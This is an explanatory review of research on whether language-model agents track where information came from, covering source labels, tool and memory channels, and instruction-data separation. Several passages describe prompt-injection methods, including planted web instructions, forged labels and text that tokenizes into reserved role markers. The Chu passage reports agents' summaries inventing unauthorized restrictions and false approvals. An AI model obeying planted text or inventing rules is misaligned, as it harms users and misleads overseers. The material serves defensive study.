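# Do language models track where information came from? Testing provenance through retrieval, memory and tools

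## What it means for a language model to track where information came from

Provenance is where a piece of information came from and what has happened to it since. A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a text. Researchers who study provenance tracking test whether such a model keeps track of the origin of what it reads, and whether that origin affects what it does. The question mattered less when people typed in all the text themselves. Developers now connect models to search engines, stores of saved notes and other programs. The resulting systems, which take actions as well as write, are called agents. One decision by an agent can depend on a user's request, a web page, a database record and a note from last month.

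Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*. A user asks an email agent to send a contract to Alice. The prompt, meaning all the text the model receives before it acts, contains the result of a lookup in a trusted directory, an out-of-date memory and a note from an untrusted outside source. The memory and the note name other recipients. If the agent sends the contract to the address in the directory, a scorer will count that as a success, and it may well be one. But the agent could have chosen that address because the directory entry came last in the prompt, and it might have used the out-of-date address if the lookup had failed. Liao and colleagues point out that a good lookup can mask the influence of the other sources.

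In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between information that influences a decision and information that supports it. A tool output can sway an action without justifying it, and a false memory can cause an action but can't support it. We can't tell from a correct final answer alone whether the information behind it supported it or only influenced it.

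### How the material reaches the model

A language model of this kind receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are units such as words or pieces of words. The directory entry, the old memory and the outside note all arrive in that sequence. The model receives no separate record of where each one came from, so any information it can use about their origins must be in the tokens or their order.

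The host software, the application that runs the model and connects it to other programs, stores the conversation as a list of messages and assigns each one a role, which the model does not choose. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, the roles are system (messages from OpenAI), developer (messages from whoever built the application), user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool (the output of some program). When the software turns the list into tokens, it adds special markers to show where each message begins and which role it has. The words of Alice's directory entry become much the same tokens in a user message as in a tool message, and the difference is in the markers around them.

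A channel is the route by which content reaches the model, and channels differ in how much information about the content's origin they preserve. In a tool call, the model writes a message addressed to a named program, such as the directory, with "Alice" as the search term. The host software runs the program, appends the output to the conversation as a new message with the tool role, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The request remains in the conversation next to the result, so quite a lot about the result's origin is recoverable.

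Retrieval has looser conventions for marking where text came from. A search component picks passages from a collection of documents, and the host pastes them into the prompt, with or without a title or web address. The passages can go into a tool message or a user message. OpenAI's user role is meant for what end users type, but it can also serve as "a catch-all" for other data that the model should have. Retrieved text can therefore be labeled "user" even though the user may never have seen it.

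Memory systems store information for later sessions, usually after rewriting it. In a step called memory consolidation, a model turns past interactions into short notes. The host stores the notes and pastes a few of them into the prompt in a later session. If a stranger writes that Alice has changed her address, the note may keep the new address but omit who sent it. The model then can't recover the sender from the note, however carefully it reads. Text can also be lost within a single conversation. ChatGPT truncates conversations that grow too long, and OpenAI warns that users may not know which parts the model can still see.

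### Claimed, role-based and authenticated provenance

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, distinguish three notions of provenance, and it matters which one a test varies.

Claimed provenance is what a text says about its own origin. The outside note might open with "From the company directory:", which its writer could add even if it were false. A source label, meaning words in the prompt that state where a claim came from, is claimed provenance even when an honest researcher added it.

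Role-based provenance is the origin implied by a message's position in the conversation format. The directory's answer arrives in a message with the tool role, and the author of an outside note cannot ordinarily change the role of the message that carries it. But the role's reliability depends on how the host labels messages. OpenAI notes that developers using its programming interface can send "assistant" messages that no assistant generated. And any web page that a browser tool fetches gets the same tool role as the company directory's answer.

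Authenticated provenance is origin established outside the text. Kawada and Kellis's example is a message authentication code, a short tag that the directory service computes from its output and a secret key. Ordinary code outside the conversation checks the tag against the key, without involving the model. A forger without the key has a negligible chance of producing a tag that passes. Wording can't authenticate origin in this way. Kawada and Kellis prove that if a model gives extra trust to text of a certain form, anyone who can write text the model reads can gain that trust by using the same form. A valid tag shows only that the directory produced this address, which may be out of date if Alice changed addresses yesterday.

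### Authority is a separate matter from truth

In this literature, a source has authority when it is permitted to settle a particular decision. The outside note may give Alice's correct new address but have no authority over where a contract goes. The directory may have that authority even if its address for her is wrong. Liao and colleagues write that evidence without authorization "need not be false or malicious"; much of it is harmless material left over from earlier work.

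A source's authority also depends on the decision it is used for. A calendar can reliably show that the user is free at three o'clock on Tuesday, but an agent shouldn't book a meeting on that basis alone, because the calendar doesn't show that the user wants one. The email agent likewise decides to send an email and then chooses a recipient. The stale memory conflicts with the directory about the recipient, but it doesn't suggest an alternative to sending the email. Liao and colleagues therefore judge each piece of context separately for the choice of tool and for each argument, meaning each value the agent fills in when it calls the tool.

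In this scheme, the application supplies the rule about which source may settle what, but people don't always agree on how to apply that rule to cases. Three outside annotators with PhD-level training relabeled 300 such decisions using a written guide. For each decision, they sorted eight pieces of context into valid, invalid, neutral or excluded. Exact agreement was 0.67, and Fleiss' kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.61. The answer key for a test of whether a model respects authority is therefore itself uncertain.

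### The rule that developers intend

Developers have written down how models should handle part of this, in a rule usually called the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI calls its version the "chain of command". The October 2025 text ranks instructions by where they appear, starting with root rules in the document itself, then system messages, developer messages, user messages and default guidelines. Tool messages, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages rank below all of these and have no authority. If a web page tells language models to put a certain link in their replies, the model should treat that sentence as information about the page and leave the link out.

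A higher-ranking message can delegate authority to a lower-ranking one. For example, a user who asks a coding agent to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the instructions in the project's own files. OpenAI wants the model to consider the specific call that produced a tool's output when deciding how much to trust it. In its view, an AGENTS.md file (instructions for coding agents) in the current directory is likely more trustworthy than a stuff.txt in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves no trust. All three would arrive under the tool role, so the role markers wouldn't distinguish them, and a model following the rule would have to use the file path or web address in the call.

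A developer can delegate some decisions to quoted text and withhold others. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer pastes a customer's preferences into the prompt in quotation marks and lets the model follow them only on matters of style. They include a thank-you line at the end of each reply and any shipping discount the customer requests. If the customer requests free shipping, the right reply includes the thank-you line but declines the request.

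The instruction hierarchy is mainly about which commands a model should follow, and it gives much less guidance on which facts to believe. A tool result can be the best evidence in the prompt even if the model shouldn't follow instructions in it. In the email case, the user has more authority than the directory, but the directory has the address. A model that discounted everything in tool messages would be safe from malicious web pages, but it couldn't rely on the directory to send the contract. Good results on the instruction hierarchy are therefore evidence about obedience, and only indirectly about whether the model weighs facts by their source.

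On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a newer version of the document that groups the guidance around five values. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports new material on memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) says this material addresses proportionate use, privacy and the user's control.

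The Model Spec sets a target that OpenAI's models don't always meet. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists several reasons, including a general form of the email problem, in which a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in a new situation. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reported overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover the whole document, including tone and personality, so they don't measure how often a model mixes up its sources.

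### Four claims that people run together

"The model tracks provenance" can mean any of four things:

1. The model responds to source labels.
2. It responds to the channel.
3. It keeps the origin after delay and rewriting.
4. It uses the origin correctly in decisions.

Evidence for one of these is often mistaken for evidence of the others, and no existing test covers them all. Wang and colleagues cataloged 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that evaluates the complete chain of provenance in an agent's run.

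Response to labels is the easiest to test. The tester labels a sentence "trusted current record", then changes only the label to "untrusted external note" and compares the outputs. The model fails if a conflicting address for Alice influences its answer equally under both labels. Liao and colleagues ran a test of this kind, and they describe their own marker as "not an operational provenance channel". Passing is a good but modest result, because it shows only that the model responds to words about a source, as it does to words about most things.

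To test whether a model tracks the channel through which text arrived, the tester removes the labels and moves the same sentence between, for example, a user message and a tool result. The tool result may be a prewritten message in the tool position (a simulated channel) or the output of a program that runs during the test (a live channel). A simulated channel leaves out anything the real program would have added or garbled. An agent fails if it reads "forward this to the address below" on a web page and obeys as if the user had typed it. It also fails if it mistakes the typed words "directory result:" in a user message for an actual directory result, because it is relying on the claimed provenance even though the role markers contradict it.

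Whether an agent can keep track of a source over time, as its notes are rewritten, depends on the memory system as well as the model. In a typical failure, an agent reads an address for Alice in a stranger's email and a week later states it as an established fact. Either the stored note no longer included the source, or it did and the model ignored it. These faults produce the same answer but need different repairs, so a tester needs to check the stored note.

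Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied a related failure. Agents on long jobs compress their history into a summary, and a fresh instance of the agent carries on from there. Chu built artificial tasks with a ledger of what the agent had permission to do, and checked the summaries of two open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) against it. Restrictions with no basis in the record appeared in 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's, and false approvals appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%. These could be undercounts, because the two AI readers that confirmed the cases saw only summaries that a rule had already flagged. In the development data, most of the invented restrictions followed the agent's own earlier reasoning that an action needed approval, and the summary then presented that guess as policy. When Chu replaced the false approvals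 with neutral filler, unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, in an analysis not planned beforehand, and from 17 to 11 in 48 runs on a later set.

Correct use is the claim that matters most to someone deploying an agent, and an agent can fail it even when it correctly identifies where information came from. For example, it may correctly tell a tester that the second address came from "an outside note", then send the contract there anyway. Kawada and Kellis found a similar gap involving an answer's validity rather than its origin. On problems made of logical constraints, models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when they only had to check it still adopted that answer 93 to 100% of the time when they received it as evidence. The same may not be true of knowledge about sources, but a model's correct statement about a source is still weak grounds for predicting how the model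 will use information from it.

An agent can also make the reverse error. If it refuses the directory's address because the address came from a tool, it has identified the origin correctly but misjudged its authority. When the directory, the memory and the note are all in the prompt, misplaced reliance on the note may not change the outcome. To detect that reliance, a tester has to remove the directory lookup or change the address in the note, then check whether the contract goes somewhere else.

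## Changing only the source label in the prompt

The simplest test for provenance tracking uses a matched pair, meaning two prompts that are identical except for one feature, in this case the source label on a claim. Both prompts contain the same task with a known right answer, such as emailing Alice's contract, and the same policy on which kinds of source may settle the decision. Both also contain the same claim, worded identically and in the same position, for example that Alice uses a different address. The tester runs the model once with the claim labeled as coming from a source the policy permits, and once with it labeled as coming from a source the policy rules out.

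Keeping the rest of the prompt fixed helps rule out other explanations for a change in the model's answer. Position alone can change an answer, so a claim that moves when its label changes might gain influence from its new position. A claim reworded to suit its source might gain influence from its tone. Hosted models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so the tester should repeat some runs unchanged to measure how often this happens.

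The tester can let the model write out its action in both runs and check whether the recipient changes. Comparing the probability that the model assigns to the right recipient is more sensitive, because this probability can fall a long way before the action changes.

### Experiments that vary the named source

Psychologists first used this method on people. In a 1951 study by Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss, American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied the same question in 13 open-weight models. They built 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, buildings and events, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. They attributed the two versions to invented sources, such as a civil registry and a social media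 user called @GrantedMortal7505, and measured how much each answer's probability changed from its value in a prompt without sources. They ran every pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for a position.

Eleven of the 13 models favored both kinds of institution (governments and newspapers) over both kinds of individual (named people and social media users). But when the social media user's version appeared twice under the same name, every model preferred it to the government's version. Putting two users' names above a single copy of the claim did not have this effect, and the models still preferred the government's version. When Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition, the effect of repetition weakened, but the original ranking mostly didn't return.

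A common variant appends a one-line endorsement of a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, kept each question's wrong option fixed and varied who endorsed it. They counted how often models that had answered correctly without the line switched to the endorsed option. Across four models, the switch rate was 41.1% when the line said a subject expert chose the option and 12.5% when it said most people did. With the expert line, the rate ranged from 17.0% for GPT-5.4 to 66.0% for Gemma 4. They also described the endorser as a source that is correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma's switch rate rose from 1.3% at the lowest stated accuracy to 58.6% at the highest, but Qwen3-32B's stayed between 26% and 28%.

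Small differences in wording can confound this design. The expert and the majority "chose" an option, but the student in the same experiment "guessed" it, so we can't attribute the student's results to the source alone. Ravikiran and Vohra also didn't report how often an irrelevant filler sentence moved a model to the same wrong option. Without that figure, a rate as low as the 1.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when another AI endorsed the option could be noise.

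Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, varied the endorser's expertise across four levels. On medical exam questions, a small DeepSeek-R1 model lost 1.9 percentage points of accuracy when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer and 35.6 points when a board-certified physician did. The physician's endorsement also made the model more confident in its answers. On algebra problems, Qwen-2.5-14B scored higher with a wrong endorsement than with none, whoever the endorser was. The added line evidently had some effect besides naming a source, which is a reason to compare labels with each other rather than with an unlabeled prompt.

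*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) used a stronger label, "the verified source". When a note credited a wrong answer to that source, seven of the eight models, all but Gemini 3.1 Pro, abandoned 45 to 88% of the trivia answers they had gotten right. Kumar and Chopra also varied how authoritative the note sounded in the five open-weight models, and a hedged note always overturned the fewest answers.

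The models in these endorsement studies may not have been at fault. Learning that a verified source disagrees is a reason to reconsider, and the models could not find out that the tester had invented the endorsement. Ravikiran and Vohra therefore describe their measure as one of answer instability and don't claim that all deference is irrational. A tester needs a rule about what a label permits before calling a response to it right or wrong.

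### What else a label can convey

A label may convey information about the source that is unrelated to its reliability. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on social and political topics, each under ten conditions, one with no author and nine with different authors. Average agreement was above 90% when no author was given. It fell in all four models when the author was "a person from China". Deepseek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, 6 percentage points overall and 24 points on international politics.

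In one case, Deepseek Reasoner gave 85% agreement to a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when its author was "a person", and 0% when the author was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should be expected to accept the One-China principle. The label had changed the model's assumption about what the author should say, which is separate from how much to believe the author.

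The effect of the source label also depends on the content of the claim. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes an experiment in which models rated empty but profound-sounding statements credited to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People tend to find such statements more credible from the scientist, but most of the models found them more credible from the spiritual leader when they used New Age language. When the statements used the vocabulary of physics, the spiritual leader's ratings fell and the scientist's changed little. Testing only one kind of statement would have led to the wrong general conclusion about which source the models trust.

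Real names bring in whatever the model learned about them in training. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of vision-language models, which take images as well as text, found a correlation of 0.88 between a model's credibility ratings of news brands and those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets. The largest exception was the *Daily Mail*, which the website graded low and the model rated mildly favorably. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found that preferences for particular sources sometimes override the content completely, and that simple instructions in the prompt often fail to remove them. A test that uses a famous name as the label therefore measures the model's response to that particular name as well as its response to being given a source. Invented sources and plain status labels avoid this problem.

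### Recognizing the better source and using it

If changing a label has no effect, the model may not have detected the difference, or it may have detected it and given it no weight. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, separated these possibilities. In their invented scenarios, two sources contradict each other, one with a record of seven verified reports out of eight and the other with four out of eight. In separate requests, they asked each model which source had the better record and which version of events it would choose. They then swapped the two records and changed nothing else.

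Several models recognized the better source almost every time but differed enormously in what they did with it. Exchanging the records changed how often the models chose a given version by:

- 100 percentage points for GPT-6 Sol
- 88 for Kimi K2.6
- 33 for Claude Opus 4.7
- 6 for GPT-5.4
- 0 for Qwen3.8-27B

When nothing else separates the reports, the better record should determine which one the model chooses. If swapping the records doesn't change the model's choices, this suggests that it is ignoring information it can report correctly when asked. Some of these models were strongly affected by the order of the text, which should be irrelevant. Changing the order moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points, while swapping the records moved them by less than one point.

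Zhang and colleagues changed this behavior by editing the prompt. Restating the relevant facts just before the decision raised Qwen3.5-27B's response to the exchanged records from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Adding a rule about how to weigh evidence raised it to 64.4. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, stayed below one point under the same treatments. A model's failure to respond to a source may depend on the prompt, so a tester should report results with and without an explicit rule.

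### A test based on permission

Liao and colleagues test whether models follow rules about which sources may settle a decision, which avoids the question of how much credence an expert or a newspaper deserves. Under these rules, the current user's requests, trusted current records and explicit policies can settle a decision, but outside notes, outdated records and records that belong to another customer or order cannot.

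They prepared 450 tasks. They wrote 250 themselves and adapted 100 from Tau2, a benchmark of simulated retail and airline service, and 100 from BFCL, a benchmark of calls to software functions. Each task has one right next action and eight pieces of context that the tester can add or remove. The tester checks three decisions in each task, the choice of tool and two of its arguments, which makes 1,350 decisions in total.

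For every decision, Liao and colleagues removed all unauthorized competing material from the prompt, then added a single claim that either supported the right answer or competed with it. In a task where the right tool is Exchange Items, the supporting claim is "C3100 requests an item exchange" and the competing claim is "Cancel Order, not Exchange Items". Each claim appeared once with the status TRUSTED_CURRENT and once with UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL. A model that strictly followed the policy would give no weight to anything with the untrusted status.

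To score a prompt, they fed the model the right answer one token at a time and recorded the probability $q_t$ that it gave to each token, given the tokens before it. The score is the sum of the log-odds of the $m$ tokens:

$$v = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \left[\log q_t - \log(1 - q_t)\right]$$

A token with a probability of 0.5 adds nothing to the score, one at 0.9 adds about 2.2, and one at 0.1 subtracts about 2.2. Longer answers have more terms, so scores for different answers aren't comparable, and the test compares scores only for the same answer under different prompts.

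Averaged over four open-weight models, a competing claim lowered the score by 2.079 with the trusted label and by 1.098 with the untrusted one. A supporting claim raised it by 0.448 with the trusted label and lowered it by 0.052 with the untrusted one. The effect of the label is the difference within each kind of claim:

$$\text{competing: } 2.079 - 1.098 = 0.981$$

$$\text{supporting: } 0.448 - (-0.052) = 0.500$$

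The label made about twice as much difference to a claim that contradicted the right answer (0.981) as to one that agreed with it (0.500). The gap between the two effects is 0.481, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.413 to 0.550.

For example, if a single-token answer starts at a probability of 90%, a drop of 2.079 would take it to 53%, and a drop of 1.098 would take it to 75%. The untrusted label removed roughly half the effect of the competing claim, but under the policy, it should have removed all of it.

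The averages hide large differences between models. Untrusted support produced a rise of 1.190 in Qwen3-4B and a fall of 1.178 in Llama-3.3-70B, so the average change of −0.052 does not mean that the models ignored it. Llama also accounts for most of the 0.481 average, with 1.396 compared with an average of 0.176 for the other three models.

Another weakness of the 0.481 is that the supporting and competing claims are different sentences. Liao and colleagues therefore treat it as secondary and rely more on a control that uses one claim throughout, which is their best evidence that the label itself has an effect. They took a competing claim already in the prompt, changed only its label, and measured how much the score recovered when they deleted the claim. The score recovered by 1.15 log-odds more when the claim carried the trusted label, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.33. The gap was positive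 in all four models they ran, from 0.58 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite to 1.94 in Qwen3-4B.

### From scores to actions

A change in score matters to a user only if it changes what the model does. Liao and colleagues had five models write out complete actions under both source labels. Switching the label changed the decision in 5.4% of pairs with a competing claim and 1.7% of pairs with a supporting claim.

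In the competing cases, replacing the trusted label with the untrusted one corrected a wrong answer in 4.0% of pairs and made a right answer wrong in 1.2%. An answer counts as wrong if it differs from the one fixed in advance, even though a trusted current record that says to cancel an order could reasonably change what the agent should do. The error rate under the untrusted label is easier to interpret because the policy forbids the model to use the claim at all. The models made errors in 6.7% of decisions before the claim was added and in 9.5% with an untrusted competing claim.

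All these runs included the policy. Without it, errors with an untrusted competing claim rose to 14.9%. The table gives the results by model.

| Model | Difference in label effects on the score | Decisions changed by the label, competing / supporting claim | Errors with an untrusted competing claim, without / with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.309 | 0.8% / 0.6% | 5.1% / 3.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.127 | 1.2% / 0.3% | 7.6% / 6.0% |
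| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.093 | 1.9% / 0.1% | 20.8% / 2.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.396 | 8.3% / 1.0% | 13.7% / 7.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | not run | 15.0% / 6.3% | 27.2% / 28.1% |
| All models | 0.481 | 5.4% / 1.7% | 14.9% / 9.5% |

The policy helped Mistral far more than any other model and did not help DeepSeek. Part of the benefit had little to do with sources, since the policy also reduced errors when the competing claim was trusted, from 15.9% to 12.2%. Changing the label changed almost the same share of decisions without the policy (5.1%) as with it (5.4%). However, the gap between the error rates for trusted and untrusted claims widened from 1.0 to 2.7 points, so the policy may have helped the models a little to use the label as intended.

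The form of the label also seems to matter. In their main test, Liao and colleagues only attached a status line to the competing material, which changed 0.8% of Qwen3-4B's decisions and 1.9% of Mistral's. In a separate comparison, they rewrote the material so that it read as trusted and current, and each model switched away from the original right answer in 26.4% of decisions. A rewrite can change more than the source, including which action is authorized, so the larger figure doesn't measure the effect of the label alone. But a tester who tries only one wording could badly misjudge a model, and phrasing can matter even when a claim stays within the user's own message.

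### Removing the evidence the agent should use

A tester can remove good evidence to expose an influence it masks. In one baggage task from Liao and colleagues, the current user authorizes two bags, but an out-of-date preference elsewhere in the prompt is for four. Qwen3-4B answered two. When they deleted the user's authorization, it answered four. When they deleted the old preference as well, it answered two again.

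They did the same for each authorized piece of evidence in each decision, which gave 12,120 comparisons across four models. Each comparison used the full prompt, a prompt without that one piece, and a prompt that also lacked every unauthorized competitor. The baggage pattern, in which the model was right on the first prompt, wrong on the second and right on the third, occurred in 2.4% of comparisons, ranging from 0.5% to 4.1% across models. The answers to the two reduced prompts differed much more often, in 24.6% of comparisons.

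The design doesn't establish that the unauthorized material caused the error in that 2.4%. The last prompt removes all the unauthorized competitors together, so it can't show which of them mattered or whether they mattered only in combination. The deletions can also leave too little information to determine the answer. With both the authorization and the old preference gone, Qwen3-4B may have guessed two.

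Qwen3-4B's error rates are another reason for caution. It made errors on 27.4% of prompts with the unauthorized competitors and 27.3% of prompts without them, so removing the competitors introduced about as many errors as it corrected. Some cases of the 2.4% pattern could occur because the model becomes erratic when a prompt loses important evidence, regardless of what else the prompt contains.

The removal test also depends on people's judgments about which pieces are authorized. The three outside annotators agreed with one another more often when deciding whether a piece was an unauthorized competitor (85.4%) than when choosing among all four categories. Their consensus matched the original labels in 78.9% of cases. Liao and colleagues built the removal prompts from their own labels, so the 2.4% figure still includes disputed cases.

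To look for pieces of context that matter only in combination, they also scored every subset of the eight pieces, or 256 prompts per decision. For two pieces $a$ and $b$, the interaction is what remains of their joint effect after subtracting their separate effects:

$$I(a,b) = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing)$$

Here $v(\varnothing)$ is the score with none of the eight pieces present. The same subtraction extends to larger groups. Unauthorized competitors made up a larger share of the strong interactions than expected by chance in the average over incomplete prompts, but not in deletions from the full prompt. The excess also disappeared when Liao and colleagues compared these pieces with others that offered a rival value for the same decision. The interactions may therefore come from the conflict between values, so they aren't good evidence that the models treat unauthorized sources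 differently.

### What a response to the label establishes

Liao and colleagues deliberately put unauthorized material into their tasks, so their percentages don't estimate how often a deployed agent goes wrong. Their scoring method needs the probability of each token in a chosen answer, which closed models don't usually provide. A cruder yes-or-no version, tried on two older closed models, showed the expected difference for GPT-4o-mini but not for GPT-4o.

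Their label only stands in for source authority, and they did not test retrieval, memory or tool channels. They also included no forged labels, so we can't tell from the results whether a model would spot one.

The results are most useful to developers whose host software adds the source labels and removes fake ones. For these models, an accurate label roughly halves the effect of a competing claim on the score, and some of the remaining effect carries over to the agent's actions. Tests that vary the channel, either alone or independently of the label, are needed to find out whether a model would discount the same claim when no label names its source.

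## What the text a model reads can reveal about its origin

A label such as "trusted current record" is useful only if outsiders can't write it, because a model that trusts the label will trust it no matter who wrote it. Kawada and Kellis prove this for every rule that uses only the text, including rules a model learns in training.

### When two origins can produce the same text

In this section, the transcript means everything the model reads. If the same transcript could have come from either of two origins, such as a company's billing database or an outside note, a rule that uses only the transcript will give the same verdict in both cases because its input is the same. It will therefore be wrong in one of them.

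A rule of this kind can still be right most of the time. As an invented example, suppose that a certain phrase appears in 90% of genuine billing records and 1% of outside notes, and that records and notes are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a text containing the phrase is genuine is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.90}{0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.01} = 0.989$$

If outside writers learn the phrase and put it in 90% of their notes, the same calculation gives 0.5, the probability before anyone looked at the text.

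Total variation distance measures how far apart two origins are in the texts they produce. If $Q_1(t)$ and $Q_0(t)$ are the probabilities that each origin produces the text $t$, the distance is

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \left|Q_1(t) - Q_0(t)\right|$$

The total variation distance (TV) between texts from the two origins is 0 if both origins produce each text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both. When the origins are equally common, even the best rule for guessing the origin from the text has an error rate of $(1 - \mathrm{TV})/2$. If the rule checks only whether a particular phrase appears, TV is the difference between how often the phrase appears in texts from each origin.

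| Outside notes containing the phrase | Probability that a text with the phrase is genuine | TV | Minimum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.9% | 0.89 | 5.5% |
| 30% | 75% | 0.60 | 20% |
| 90% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

In the top row, the best rule accepts a text as genuine if it contains the phrase. It wrongly rejects 10% of genuine records and wrongly accepts 1% of notes, for an average error of 5.5%. This assumes records and notes are equally common. If only one text in a hundred were genuine, a text containing the phrase would have just a 48% chance of being genuine, even before anyone copied the phrase.

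Kawada and Kellis also show that the average trust a model gives the two origins can differ by at most TV multiplied by the difference between the most and least trust the model ever gives. Suppose a model adds 2 points of trust when it sees the phrase and none otherwise. At first, genuine records gain 1.8 points on average and outside notes gain 0.02, a gap of 1.78, which equals the bound of $2 \times 0.89$. Once the notes use the phrase as often as the genuine records do, both gain 1.8 points on average.

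If a text carries an authentication tag made with a secret key of $\kappa$ bits, a writer without the key can pass the check with a probability of at most $2^{-\kappa}$. The minimum error is then at most $2^{-(\kappa+1)}$, or about $1.5 \times 10^{-39}$ for a 128-bit key.

The proof bounds what a rule can guarantee, but it doesn't estimate how often models are fooled. A phrase can remain good evidence for years if nobody has a reason to copy it. A model can also do much worse than the best possible rule, so a high TV doesn't mean that the model separates the origins well.

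*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) had already applied the same error formula inside the model. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "the" gets the same embedding in a developer's instructions as in a stranger's note, so the embedding alone can't reveal where the word came from. In later layers, the numbers also depend on the surrounding text. Pant and colleagues assume, without proving it, that these later numbers overlap for trusted and untrusted text. Their argument is therefore weaker for the layers that matter most, where the model has been able to use context.

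### The objection that everything is tokens

Someone could object that these results make the term "provenance tracking" meaningless. The marker that opens a tool message and the words "From the company directory:" are both made of tokens. A model that responds to either is responding to its input text, so it seems arbitrary to call the first response provenance tracking and the second a reaction to textual cues.

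One reply is that the two signals differ in who can write them. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, distinguishes the claims inside a memory record or web page, which an attacker writes, from the roles, the system prompt and any check that runs outside the model, which the host controls. In terms of the proof, if outsiders can never produce a certain marker, then no transcript can occur in which that marker labels their text. The two origins can then be fully separable even though the marker is a token.

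The reply depends on the host being the only one who can write the reserved markers. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, tested this in 256 widely downloaded open-weight models. They checked whether the tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens, could turn text inside an ordinary message into one of those markers. With default settings, all 256 tokenizers could. A setting that developers often recommend as a fix still left 56.6% of them exposed, because it protects only the markers that a model's publisher has registered as special, and many publishers hadn't registered the ones around tool calls and tool results.

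This fault is in the software around the model and can be fixed there. Yang and colleagues changed the tokenizer so that no text corresponds to a reserved marker and only the host can insert one. On prompts without attacks, the tokens were unchanged, and average accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 89.1% without the change. Deployments therefore differ in whether only the host can write the role markers, and a tester should check this before treating a model's response to these markers as evidence about provenance.

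Even a marker that outsiders can't write helps only if the model relies on it. Yang and colleagues compared text that only looked like a message boundary with text that produced the real markers. When the system message only stated the task, the lookalike text raised the success rate of planted instructions by an average of 30.4 percentage points across five models. The real markers added another 7.1 points. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) also found that models can judge a text's role by its style rather than its tag when the two conflict.

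The real markers mattered more when the system message also told the model to treat the user's text as data. In Llama-3.1-8B, planted instructions succeeded 98.3% of the time with real markers and 50.0% with lookalikes. In Ministral-3-8B, the figures were 99.0% and 23.3%. The wording was the same in each comparison, so these models must have been responding to the markers.

The objection is therefore right that being made of tokens doesn't show whether a signal is good evidence of origin. A tester needs to know who can write the signal, whether the model relies on it, and which sources it distinguishes. The company directory and a random web page, for example, share the same tool marker. Pant and colleagues point out that position has a similar weakness, because it records where a token sits in the sequence, not who wrote it.

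### Giving the model a signal that text cannot carry

The host can pass the model a separate origin label with each token, and no wording inside a message can change that label. Pant and colleagues exclude such designs from their impossibility result, provided that the label can't be overwritten as the model processes the text.

Researchers proposed these designs after finding that ordinary models separate their inputs poorly. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for distinguishing instructions to follow from data to process. Putting instructions in the system message and data in the user message wasn't enough. Neither changing the prompt nor further training separated the two reliably while keeping the models useful.

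*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a second embedding to each token's usual one. The model learns four of these, one each for system text, user text, data and its own output. The word "send" therefore starts with a different vector in a system message than in a retrieved document.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) applies a fixed rotation to the embeddings of data tokens. It groups the numbers in each embedding into pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. Instruction tokens are unchanged. The rotation adds no learned parameters, but the model needs further training to use it. Zverev and colleagues trained on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples, none containing attacks.

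The researchers then placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. Across six models, the rotation raised the score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over versions that marked the boundary with special tokens and an explanation in the prompt. The segment embeddings did not consistently improve the score. Their separation between instructions and data fell in later layers to about the level of a standard model.

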